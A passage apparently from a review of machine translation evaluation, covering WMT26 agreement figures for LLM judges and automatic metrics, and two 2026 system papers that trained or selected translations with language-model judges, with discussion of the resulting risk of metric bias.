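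Systems then have ratings on different passages, some harder than others. To compare them fairly, Zouhar and colleagues model the score of system *m* on passage *x* as

$$\text{score}_{x,m} = \text{quality}_m + \text{difficulty}_x + \text{noise}$$

and fill in the missing ratings from the fitted values.

*Hy-MT3* reproduces WMT26 figures on how well automatic evaluators agreed with the human scores, again measured by soft pairwise accuracy averaged over eight translation directions. The figures do not show which translation systems rose or fell in rank.

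| Evaluator | Agreement on ranking systems |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, as judge | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, as judge | 0.920 |
| chrF | 0.890 |
| COMET | 0.862 |
| xCOMET | 0.822 |
| CometKiwi | 0.724 |

chrF ranked the systems better than all three learned metrics, the reverse of what Rei and colleagues had found on output from 2019. Widespread optimization for learned metrics would produce this result, but so might other changes. The task now included instructions about style and format, which CometKiwi has no means of checking. The references were also unusual. According to WMT, they consisted of machine translations that people had edited or that the organizers had selected and reviewed automatically.

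Two system papers from 2026 show developers moving from learned metrics to language-model judges. In *North Small Translate*, Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026) describe Cohere's entry. They avoided MBR decoding and other search techniques, but trained the model with reinforcement learning on a judge's ratings. This stage left the average GEMBA score on WMT25 data almost unchanged (80.1 before, 80.0 after) and made translations worse for some low-resource languages, which they attribute to the judge's weakness in those languages. Further preference training raised the average to 81.8. They had also used GEMBA to select training data, so it may overrate the finished model. The paper discloses that its lead author is also a WMT organizer.

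The University of Amsterdam's entry, described in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026), had Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 each translate a text eight times, asking for an improvement each time. Gemini then judged the candidates in pairs, in both orders, and the one with the most wins became the output.

They had first tested possible judges on human scores from WMT25, using eight translations of each passage from different systems. Random guessing would pick the raters' favourite 12.5 percent of the time. For English–Chinese, the learned metrics picked it 14 to 18 percent of the time and Gemini 20 percent. For English–Russian, no learned metric with a reported figure did better than 17.5 percent, while Gemini reached 36 percent. Low agreement among raters limits how well any evaluator can do, especially for Chinese. Some of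 the translations also came from systems that had used learned metrics in training or decoding, which would make those metrics look worse.

Choosing Gemini is reasonable on this evidence, but it creates a new risk of metric bias. Gemini judged the candidates and also wrote half of them, and a later Gemini model was among the best evaluators at WMT26. An automatic ranking by that model could favour the Amsterdam entry much as AutoRank favoured Tower.
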